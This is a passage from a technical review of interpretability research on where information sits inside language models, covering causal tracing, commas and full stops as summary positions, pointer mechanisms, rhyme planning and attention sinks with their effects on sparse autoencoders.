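Hase and colleagues found no such relationship. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they traced 652 facts in GPT-J and compared the effect at each layer with how well ROME could overwrite the fact there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. They also designed a task closer to tracing, in which the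 edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. The tracing effect predicted success somewhat better there, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, even where tracing had found little effect. A strong enough edit can evidently override a fact without changing the weights that supplied it. This limits the usefulness of causal maps, but it barely weakens the evidence about positions. Hase and colleagues took the largest effect across all positions in each layer, so they tested whether tracing identifies the right layer, not the right token.

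Even the layers that seem important depend on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts and compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token. With swapped subjects, the peak was between a fifth and half as high and hardly stood out. A sharp peak in a single range of layers is therefore weaker evidence of storage than it looked in 2022, though Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are illusory.

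### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models use commas to store the sentiment of the words before them, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. This differs from storing information about a name at its last token, which is at least part of the name.

They first looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative words. Five methods, including a linear probe and a simple difference of averages, gave broadly similar directions. Most of the later tests used the direction from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the part of a hidden state that lies along it changes the model's answer.

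In the main test, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, classify one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every position in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so this removed 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. This was nearly half the loss from removing it everywhere, even though nobody had checked that the commas came at the end of emotional phrases. Removing random directions everywhere changed the results by less than 1%.

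The role of the commas looks smaller when measured by logit difference than by accuracy. Removing the direction everywhere reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 71%, while removing it at commas reduced it by 18%, about a quarter of the full effect.

In a second ablation, Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's hidden state with the average state of all commas at that layer. The average keeps what commas have in common, presumably including the fact that they are commas, but not what the model stored about the particular review. Accuracy fell by 19%, almost the same as when they removed only one direction. For this task, then, the model uses little review-specific information at the commas besides sentiment, and "comma" is a misleading label for that information.

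They then compared the comma with the words it follows. In a set of short stories, one character loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to continue a sentence such as "John feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". The researchers swapped in values from a story with the opposite preference, where values are the vectors that attention heads copy from a position. The change in the logit difference was:

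| What they replaced | Change |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its commas | −75% |
| The words before the commas, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words themselves. Full stops mattered less in stories with no extra text, where patching them had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference, the ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The model seems to rely more on the summary at the full stop when the original words are further back.

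Such summaries can form at words as well as at punctuation. When GPT-2 Small was given prompts of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", some attention heads copied sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly to the end of the prompt. Others first moved it to the second "movie", where later heads read it. The vector at that position therefore held an opinion of the movie, which the label "movie" would leave out.

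### Differences between models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether punctuation plays this role in other models and for logical reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on RuleTaker, a dataset of short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test whether the positions of full stops and question marks are necessary, they set the hidden states there to zero at each layer and checked whether the model could still answer. To test whether those positions are sufficient, they set the hidden states at all other positions to zero instead.

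In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. From layer 7 onwards, the model still answered well when only the full stops and question marks remained. In DeepSeek, punctuation met both conditions in just one layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none.

The result for GPT-2's late layers is not very surprising, because the question mark is the last token of the puzzle, where one would expect the answer to form. The full stops are more informative. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with the one from another puzzle, then asked about a fact that appeared only in the other puzzle. In DeepSeek, about 20% of answers matched the other puzzle in most layers, but around 60% did at layer 4. The rate in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, where replacing the words of the first sentence stopped having much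 effect. Both models thus seem to move the content of a sentence to its full stop within a few layers. In Gemma, replacing the full stop had almost no effect.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the models' context lengths or from Gemma's training by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. The researchers' own training of the models may also have contributed. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights but changed far fewer parameters in the other two models, so GPT-2 could develop behaviour more suited to these puzzles. The study shows that researchers should not assume a model summarises at punctuation without testing it, but it does not establish which property of a model is responsible.

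### Order markers and pointers

Some positions hold information about a text's structure rather than its meaning. Researchers have studied one case at length in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Part of the model's circuit passes on whether the right name was the first or the second in the sentence. The informal post *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* points out that this signal still works when researchers patch it into a sentence with a different template, where the names are at other positions, so it must encode something like "the second name" and not "the token at position 4". Such a marker also needs less information, since one bit can distinguish two names but specifying one name out of thousands takes far more.

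The post describes a quick test of whether GPT-2 Small also counts words. The prompts had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each, so the fourth word could start at various token positions. A linear probe on layer 3 predicted a word's place in the list clearly better than token position alone would, especially for the first few words. But the probe could have picked up other cues, such as which tokens begin with a space. The test also did not check whether the model uses the count, so the evidence for "fourth word" comes only from decoding, unlike the causal evidence for "second name in the sentence".

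Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found order markers at work in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model solves this in several steps:

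1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the position of each drink, it stores copies of the markers of the matching character and container. These serve as an address.
3. At the end of the prompt, it builds a pointer from the character and container in the question. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's marker ("the first drink").
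4. It uses that marker as a new pointer to find the drink itself, and retrieves the word "beer" or "coffee".

The best evidence comes from patching the colon at the end of the prompt. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee". The second story listed the characters and containers in the opposite order and had different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers patched in the colon's state from the second story at any layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they did so between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the colon held a pointer to the first drink and not yet the name of a drink. Both prompts had a colon at that position, so the token there can't explain the result. A separate experiment located the addresses at the drinks' positions, in layers 33 to 38.

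The same experiments provide some of the clearest causal evidence for the persistence assumption. In the last step, between layers 52 and 56, attention retrieves the drink from the position where its name appeared. The vector at "beer" must therefore still identify beer well past the middle of the network, in a form that attention can copy. By then it also holds the markers for Bob and the bottle, so the label "beer" is correct but incomplete.

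Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. They also examined Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the mechanism is not specific to a small model. They applied their account to a second dataset as well.

### Plans at a line break

The couplet about the carrot and the rabbit comes from an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes in detail. Anthropic researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after the first line. They suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at one position at a time, and the last word of the next line changed only when that position was the line break. In 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half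 of the poems they looked at.

Attempts to find the same thing in open models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and patched in states from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word in early layers changed the rhyme, but this lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break then began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break.

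In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Yet linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families, which shows that information can be recoverable at a position without having a measurable causal effect there. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply attend to the rhyme word and pick up information that later steps don't use.

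Those models kept using the position of the rhyme word while they wrote the second line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found a circuit in Qwen-3 models that explains how. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first and retrieves features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed". Boosting the features for a different sound at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the rest of the second line did not fit the new rhyme any better. In these models, a position at the end of a line keeps providing information about the sound of its own words, which is closer to the persistence assumption than to a stored plan.

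They did find plans over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B has features for "accountant" at the position of "is", and these help it choose "an" over "a". Removing the features made the model worse at predicting "an".

Jacopin tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break. Replacing the line break's entire hidden state at every layer with the one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. In one set of 720 samples, injecting a word's features at the line break made that word appear at the start of the next line 703 times, but the rhyme stayed the same. In these models, the state at the line break helps choose the next token but apparently has little effect on later ones.

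### What an intervention can distort

A patched model may be in a state that no real text would produce. When Tigges and colleagues replaced only the commas, the words still meant that John loves parties, while the comma carried the opposite meaning. The result shows how the model resolves that conflict, which may differ from how much it relies on commas when everything agrees. Noise and zeros are even further from normal inputs. Zhang and Nanda studied a head in GPT-2 Small that helps with the task about John and Mary. With noise in the prompt, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and patching made the head look harmful. They recommend swapping in similar words instead, so that the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text. Chauhan and colleagues found a related problem at layer 4 of GPT-2. The model answered well with only the question mark intact, but badly with everything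 intact except the full stops. They suspect that the other tokens diluted the question mark's contribution, which makes it hard to interpret what it means for a token to be "sufficient".

Tigges and colleagues also froze the attention patterns while they patched the commas, because the model could otherwise have shifted its attention away from them. This isolates the information that the heads copy, but it also prevents the model from adjusting. The −37% therefore measures how much the commas contribute under the original attention pattern, and the effect might be larger or smaller if the attention patterns could change.

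Removing part of a model can understate that part's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for a disabled one. Tigges and colleagues give this as a possible reason why their circuits did not account for all of the model's performance. Copies of the same information at other positions can also mask an effect. Ma and Rui's patches at the line break left the rhyme word in place, so a model that could read the rhyme from either position might have kept using the rhyme word. A null result therefore shows that the line break does not override the rhyme word, but is weaker evidence that the model never uses the line break.

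The position where an intervention has its largest effect is also poor evidence of where the model made its decision. Jacopin found that steering worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme. He then injected random features and measured how much they promoted their own words. Their effects were far weaker but also peaked at the last token, in all 10 trials with Gemma 2 2B and 9 of 10 with Llama 3.2 1B. The peak's location therefore partly reflects how directly a position feeds the output.

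Most of these experiments also use short, regular texts. The facts come in single sentences, the belief stories follow one template, and Ma and Rui's main patching results average over five pairs of prompts. Fixed templates let researchers match positions between prompts, but they also leave little need for a model to store information far from where it first appeared. In the stories about parties, 22 tokens of filler were enough to make the full stops matter more than the phrases they followed, so experiments with short prompts may underestimate how much models rely on positions like these full stops in documents of thousands of tokens.

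## Studies of attention sinks in language models

In most language models, attention heads send a large share of their attention to position 1, whatever token it holds. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. This is why blocking attention to it hurt predictions in Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments. In many models, the hidden state at position 1 becomes nearly the same vector for every text within the first few layers, so it gives later layers almost no information about the token there. Some punctuation marks also become sinks, and in a few model families, ordinary-looking tokens do too, halfway through the network.

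### The phenomenon and its discovery

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, in work on running language models over long streams of text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of the topic. It reports that in Llama and similar models, the first token often receives more attention than any other in 98% of heads.

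In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 Small on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, maths problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, positions in the second half of each text gave an average of 56% of their attention to position 1, compared with about 3% if they had split it equally.

A token can also attract attention because it matters, so Su and colleagues count a position as a sink only if its token carries little information. BERT's start and separator tokens fit this description, as do patches of plain background in image models.

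The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. This explains why a model might need a default target, but not why that target is the first position or how heads identify it.

Timkey and van Schijndel noticed in 2021 that a few coordinates of GPT-2's hidden states take extreme values. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed that these extreme values, known as massive activations, barely depend on the input and tend to occur at sink positions.

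### How the first position becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models. Because position 1 can attend only to itself, its attention weight is always 1 and the attention step reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$\text{Attn}_1(h_1) = W_{VO}\, h_1.$$

The matrix is the same for every prompt, and it turns almost any starting token towards one direction, $s_\star$. Sun and colleagues tested how general this is by placing each vocabulary entry in turn at the first position. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 entries developed massive activations, and the share was at least 98% in all seven models. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had received little training. The same tokens seldom developed massive activations later in a text, so the cause is the position rather than the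 token.

An early MLP then amplifies whatever lies along $s_\star$. In a few coordinates $k$, its output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k \left(s_\star \cdot \tilde h\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A vector that lines up with $s_\star$ gets enormous values in those coordinates, while most other vectors get almost nothing. This happens in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and in the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

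In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a layer where the first token's values become very large in models of many sizes and families. They named it the massive emergence layer. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, these values grow several hundredfold within the layer. The normalisation step just before the MLP contributes to this growth by enlarging the first token's vector more than the others. "A single layer" is a slight simplification, since Sun and colleagues found that the growth happens across two neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5 7B.

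The residual connection carries the large values forward through the intermediate layers, which add amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the large values by adding the same values with the opposite sign.

In the meantime, normalisation affects what the other layers can read. The models in question use

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

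followed by a learned scaling of each coordinate. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Its length is about 1,416, so normalisation multiplies every coordinate by 64/1,416, or 0.045. The two large coordinates become 45 and the rest shrink to 0.045, whereas in an ordinary hidden state they would have stayed near 1. Everything specific to the token therefore reaches the next layer at about one twenty-second of its usual strength. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.998 even if all their other coordinates are unrelated.

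The key at position 1 is a linear function of this nearly constant vector, so it is also almost the same in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that sink keys typically vary in only one or two dimensions. A head's queries can therefore easily match them by default, and attention then goes to position 1 unless another key scores higher. Heads whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys have no sink.

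If this account is right, a head needs enough dimensions to separate sink keys from other keys. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, dividing the same total attention capacity among different numbers of heads. The sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are among the heads, was 11.0% with many 8-dimensional heads and 46.0% with fewer 128-dimensional heads.

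Without a BOS token, the Space Needle sentence has "The" at position 1. After the emergence layer, the hidden state at that position would be nearly the same if the sentence began with "Paris". Shi and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so a shared start token cannot explain the similarity. The word may still be recoverable from the raw vector. If the model's prediction of the second token depends on the first, that information must have passed through the middle layers in the smaller coordinates. However, it barely affects the heads and MLPs until the cancellation.

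### Different circuits in different models

GPT-2 reaches the same result by another route. It adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and its queries include a constant, the query bias $b_Q$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ therefore contains the term

$$b_Q \cdot (W_K h_j),$$

which does not depend on $i$. If this term is large for some $j$, every position gives $j$ a high score. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first-layer MLP turns the position vector of position 1 into one with a few extreme coordinates, and that the resulting key lines up with the query bias in most deep layers. They then changed one component at a time:

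| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 1, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same stage | 99.0% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 50.3% |
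| Zero the key weights for the three most extreme coordinates | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100.0% |

The first two rows show that the token matters little to the sink. Erasing the token entirely leaves the sink intact, while changing only the position vector nearly eliminates it.

No part of this circuit is essential to sinks in general. Llama models form sinks without a query bias or added position vectors, and other researchers have found sinks in models with no position encoding. Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra attention layers in place of every MLP, and its sink ratio was 73.9%. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a fix designed for one architecture may fail on another.

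Even massive activations are optional. The next table gives results from Sun and colleagues' training runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training setup | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP step | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A function that squashes each coordinate separately, instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
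| A gate on each head, computed from the current hidden state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| A fixed gate on each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The models with extra normalisation or the squashing function still had attention sinks, although their activations were far smaller. The last row shows huge activations but few sinks. An analyst can't infer sinks from large activations, or the reverse, and has to check for both in the model being studied.

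### What sinks do

The most common view is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. The value vector at position 1 is usually short, so a head that attends there adds little to the residual stream. The gates in the table are a good test of this idea because they give the model a direct way to reduce a head's output. When the gate depended on the current hidden state, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity stayed the same. When the gate was fixed, most sinks remained. Models apparently need to reduce the output of heads depending on context, and they use sinks when the architecture provides no better way to do this.

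Sun and colleagues think that heads mainly use this to ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough, and cite the last row of the table as evidence. Excluding early positions from the training loss removed most of the sinks. But that change also altered what the whole model had to learn, so it is weaker evidence about individual heads than the gates are.

Gu and colleagues describe sinks as a guard against excessive mixing, as do Barbero and colleagues in a paper later than their one on repeated tokens. Each attention layer averages vectors from many positions, and after enough layers the positions could become hard to tell apart. Attention to a sink mixes in very little. The simplest version of this account predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, where there is more to mix. In Sun and colleagues' runs, however, the sink ratio was 46.3% with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens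 and 46.0% with 4,096.

The gating result fits this account too, since a head that does nothing also does no mixing. None of these interventions distinguishes between the two accounts. If the mixing account is right, a sink may help the persistence assumption hold at other positions by helping them keep their own tokens, even though it makes the label at position 1 nearly useless.

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* by Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) proposes a more active role, at least for sinks later in the text. In this account, the tokens after a sink attend to it, which adds the same vector to each of their representations in the residual stream. Deeper layers can then use that vector as a tag to treat the tokens as a group.

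They show how this could work with a two-layer attention model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each token has one coordinate for its number and another for a tag. In the first layer, each number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator and copies a large value from it into its own tag coordinate, while the residual connection preserves the number. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all the tagged numbers and only to them. Given 3, 7, separator, 2, 4, 6, the model outputs 4. Each tagged position still represents its own number, so labeling it with that number is correct, but the label omits that the number came after the separator.

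The paper describes this mechanism as necessary for such tasks, but the theorem proves only that a model with certain weights would average correctly as the tag value goes to infinity. The theorem does not rule out other solutions.

The evidence from a real model is also indirect. In Phi-3 Medium, a 2024 model from Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs formed clusters according to which sink a token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. They also compared three ways of deleting half the model's weights. Wanda and SparseGPT removed some of the later sinks, while OATS kept them. The three versions scored about the same on MMLU, a set of exam questions, when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the OATS version scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT version did not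 improve. This would be expected if tags help to keep examples apart. But the methods also change much else in the weights, and nobody removed a tag while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks actively oppose weak signals from other tokens. They measure how much token $j$ contributes to an attention output $o_i$ by

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

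where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix. The contributions sum to one, and a token that pushes against the output gets a negative one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which had about +0.2 with each other. Because ordinary value vectors share a direction, many tiny attention weights can add up to an unwanted push along it. The sink's value vector would cancel some of that push.

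To test this, they shrank the sink's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily, though it should hardly have changed if the sink only absorbed attention. With the vector at zero, the weak outputs of an example head all moved into the common direction. The intervention doesn't show that perplexity rose because the sink no longer opposed that direction. The sink adds a nearly constant vector, and later layers were trained with it present, so removing it could do harm whichever way it pointed. Rotating the vector without changing its length would be a better test.

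Cunningham and Cirone also found that a head's output was smallest when the sink received a share $\alpha$ of the attention well below 100%. They approximate the length of the output by

$$\lVert o_i \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \lVert \tilde v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2 \kappa^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other value vectors and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with the sink's. Take a sink vector of length 0.5 and $\kappa = 1$. With a cosine of −0.2, the minimum is 0.41, at 76% attention to the sink. With the vectors at right angles, it is 0.45, at 80%. Full attention to the sink gives 0.5 in both cases. A minimum below full attention is therefore compatible with opposition but does not require it, and in this example opposition adds only a little to the quieting.

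The best-supported of these accounts is that sinks quiet attention heads, and opposition may be part of how they do so. Tagging could occur alongside both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older explanations apply to the sink at the first token and that theirs applies to later sinks.

Models may also rely on sinks more than they need to. Shi and colleagues masked some coordinates of the attention input to make the first token's vector less rigid, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five benchmarks slightly, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, without further training.

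### Punctuation sinks and secondary sinks

Delimiters such as full stops and newlines can become sinks in almost the same way as the first token. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these delimiters line up with the learned scaling in the normalisation step, so they enter the early attention layers as unusually large vectors. Many heads at these positions then attend mostly to the position itself, regardless of the preceding tokens. This resembles position 1, which can attend only to itself, so the same fixed matrices push the vector towards $s_\star$ and the same MLP amplifies it. After normalisation, the delimiter's vector is almost identical to the first token's.

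This seems to conflict with the experiments in which full stops and commas held summaries of the preceding words. A position in the sink state is poorly suited to supplying a summary, because normalisation shrinks every coordinate except the few huge ones. The two roles probably occur mostly at different positions or in different layers, since only a few delimiters in a text have massive activations. None of the experiments covered here looked for both roles in the same model. Measuring the length of the hidden state vector would be a simple way to tell them apart, and researchers studying summaries at punctuation should do this first.

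*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* by Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describes a kind of sink that appears much later in the network. The researchers generated long solutions to competition maths problems with reasoning models and looked for hidden states with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one at the BOS token. In DeepSeek-14B, positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one solution looked normal until layer 22, where the MLP turned them into sinks. Across 75 such tokens, the MLP's input vectors had little similarity to the BOS direction, but its output vectors were almost parallel to that direction.

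Earlier layers seem to select the tokens that become sinks. By layer 19, these tokens already formed a separate cluster from other uninformative tokens. Longer MLP output vectors at layer 22 produced stronger and longer-lasting sinks. Some sinks lasted 2 layers and others 22, about half the network. They appeared when the BOS sink was weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for it.

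Wong and colleagues also found secondary sinks in all the Qwen families they tested, but not in several others, including CodeLlama. The sinks were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent after training on mathematics. The researchers take this as a sign that the sinks support reasoning, but they didn't test that, and they leave open how the sinks affect the model's output.

The three kinds of sink require different precautions. At position 1, the token label is wrong from an early layer onwards, but the analyst knows where to look, and the position never held any context to lose. A delimiter sink is harder to spot and may have taken in earlier text before it became a sink. A secondary sink may accumulate information for 22 layers before its vector changes, so its token label can be right at layer 20 and wrong at layer 23, even though the position had looked like its neighbours.

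### What sinks do to analysis tools

Attention sinks most directly affect how attention diagrams can be read. Cunningham and Cirone tested how well the attention weight alone predicts a token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The weight explained 7.9% of the variance for the first token and 44.9% for other tokens. A thick line to position 1 is therefore very weak evidence of what the head received from it.

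Sinks can also distort averages. In the earlier numerical example, the sink state has a length of 1,416, and an ordinary state with coordinates near 1 has a length of 64. In the mean over 100 positions, the sink contributes a vector of length 14, and the other 99 states together contribute one of length about 6 if they point in unrelated directions. A constant offset would not harm a linear probe, but this one shrinks as the text gets longer and grows with each additional sink. A probe on the mean of raw hidden states could therefore pick up text length or punctuation by accident.

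The effect on sparse autoencoders is harder to notice. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all variation between hidden states. This direction, the first principal component, mostly reflects massive activations. An SAE that reproduces it well gets an excellent score whatever else it misses. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

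$$\text{error outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w},$$

with both errors measured as fractions of the relevant variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction.

Massive activations also affect which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features appear important. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's performance drops when each one is deleted. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 data with different random initializations. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

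A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can build the dominant direction from one feature or from dozens that each point partly along it, and which features it uses is random. When it uses dozens, the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. Deleting one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature ranks as important even though it may not represent anything in particular. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features available to the SAE at positions with massive activations were used to build this direction. One could therefore learn hardly anything about the token or the text from a list of the active features there.

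Delisle and Tan's remedy, bypass, removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output, so the language model keeps its sinks. In the models with unstable rankings, bypass raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

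The features also became easier to interpret in some models but not in others. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. For the top-ranked features, the predictions improved in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the describing and predicting models exchanged roles. Scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

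Sparse probing, which classifies texts from a handful of features, hardly changed. With 20 features, the average difference across four tasks was less than one percentage point in every model. Bypass clearly helps anyone who ranks features by importance or relies on the reconstruction score. It adds little for a classifier that needs only a few features, and it makes the descriptions worse in some models.

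### Excluding the BOS token

Many researchers avoid these problems by leaving the first position out of their data. This works well in Llama-3.1-8B because the massive activations occur mainly at that position. Excluding it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after the first position was excluded, so other positions must also have carried massive activations.

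Other filters use the hidden state. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, removed states of extreme length from their training data but did not state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed only about 0.8% of the states in early and middle layers, and the reported error then nearly matched the error outside the dominant direction. When Cunningham and Cirone tested which tokens matter, they excluded every token whose state had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the BOS state. They argue that deleting sinks damages a model so badly that it would distort a comparison of meaningful tokens.

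Excluding sinks discards different information depending on the model and the filter. If the text starts with a BOS token, the first position always holds that token and can't receive information from other positions, so its state carries no information about the text. In a model without a BOS token, the first position holds a real word, and excluding it discards whatever information about that word remains there. A filter based on length or similarity also removes delimiters and secondary sinks, whose states may still contain information from earlier in the text. If Zhang and colleagues are right about tags, such a filter also removes the positions that the tags come from.

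Excluding a sink from the data is also different from removing it from the input. A study that ignores position 1 when it trains a probe leaves the model's computation unchanged. Deleting the BOS token changes the computation, because the next token moves into position 1 and almost certainly becomes the new sink. In the Space Needle sentence, that token would be "The". With the BOS token in place, "The" would be at position 2, which would be much more likely to keep representing it.

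## Experiments that change the model: register tokens and repeated token input

Attention sinks suggest that language models need at least one position for something other than representing its input. Researchers can investigate what that is by giving a model a separate place to do it. If the ordinary positions then keep more of their own input, the model was probably overwriting them to do the computation that moved to the new place. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) applies this reasoning to image models, where extra tokens let the network compute internally without altering the vectors for parts of the image.

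A negative result is weaker evidence, because a model may not learn to use register tokens even if doing so would help. A second kind of experiment gives each position its input token again at every layer and checks whether the model performs better. An improvement would suggest that ordinary models have too little information about the input token in later layers.

### Registers in image models

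A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as an input token. It has no causal mask, so every patch can use information from the whole image. Most of these models also have a classification token, an extra input with no image content whose final vector summarises the image.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that a few patches, mostly in plain background, had much longer hidden-state vectors than the rest. A linear classifier trained to name the object in the image from a single patch's vector was far more accurate with the long vectors than with ordinary ones. Decoders were less accurate at recovering a patch's location and pixels from the long vectors. These positions had apparently lost local detail and taken on information about the whole image.

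The remedy was to add a few learned vectors, called registers, to the input and discard them at the output. The long patch vectors disappeared in models trained this way. Memory Transformers had already used extra learned vectors for translation in 2020. The practice has since become routine, and Su and colleagues report that the image model DINOv3 has four registers as standard.

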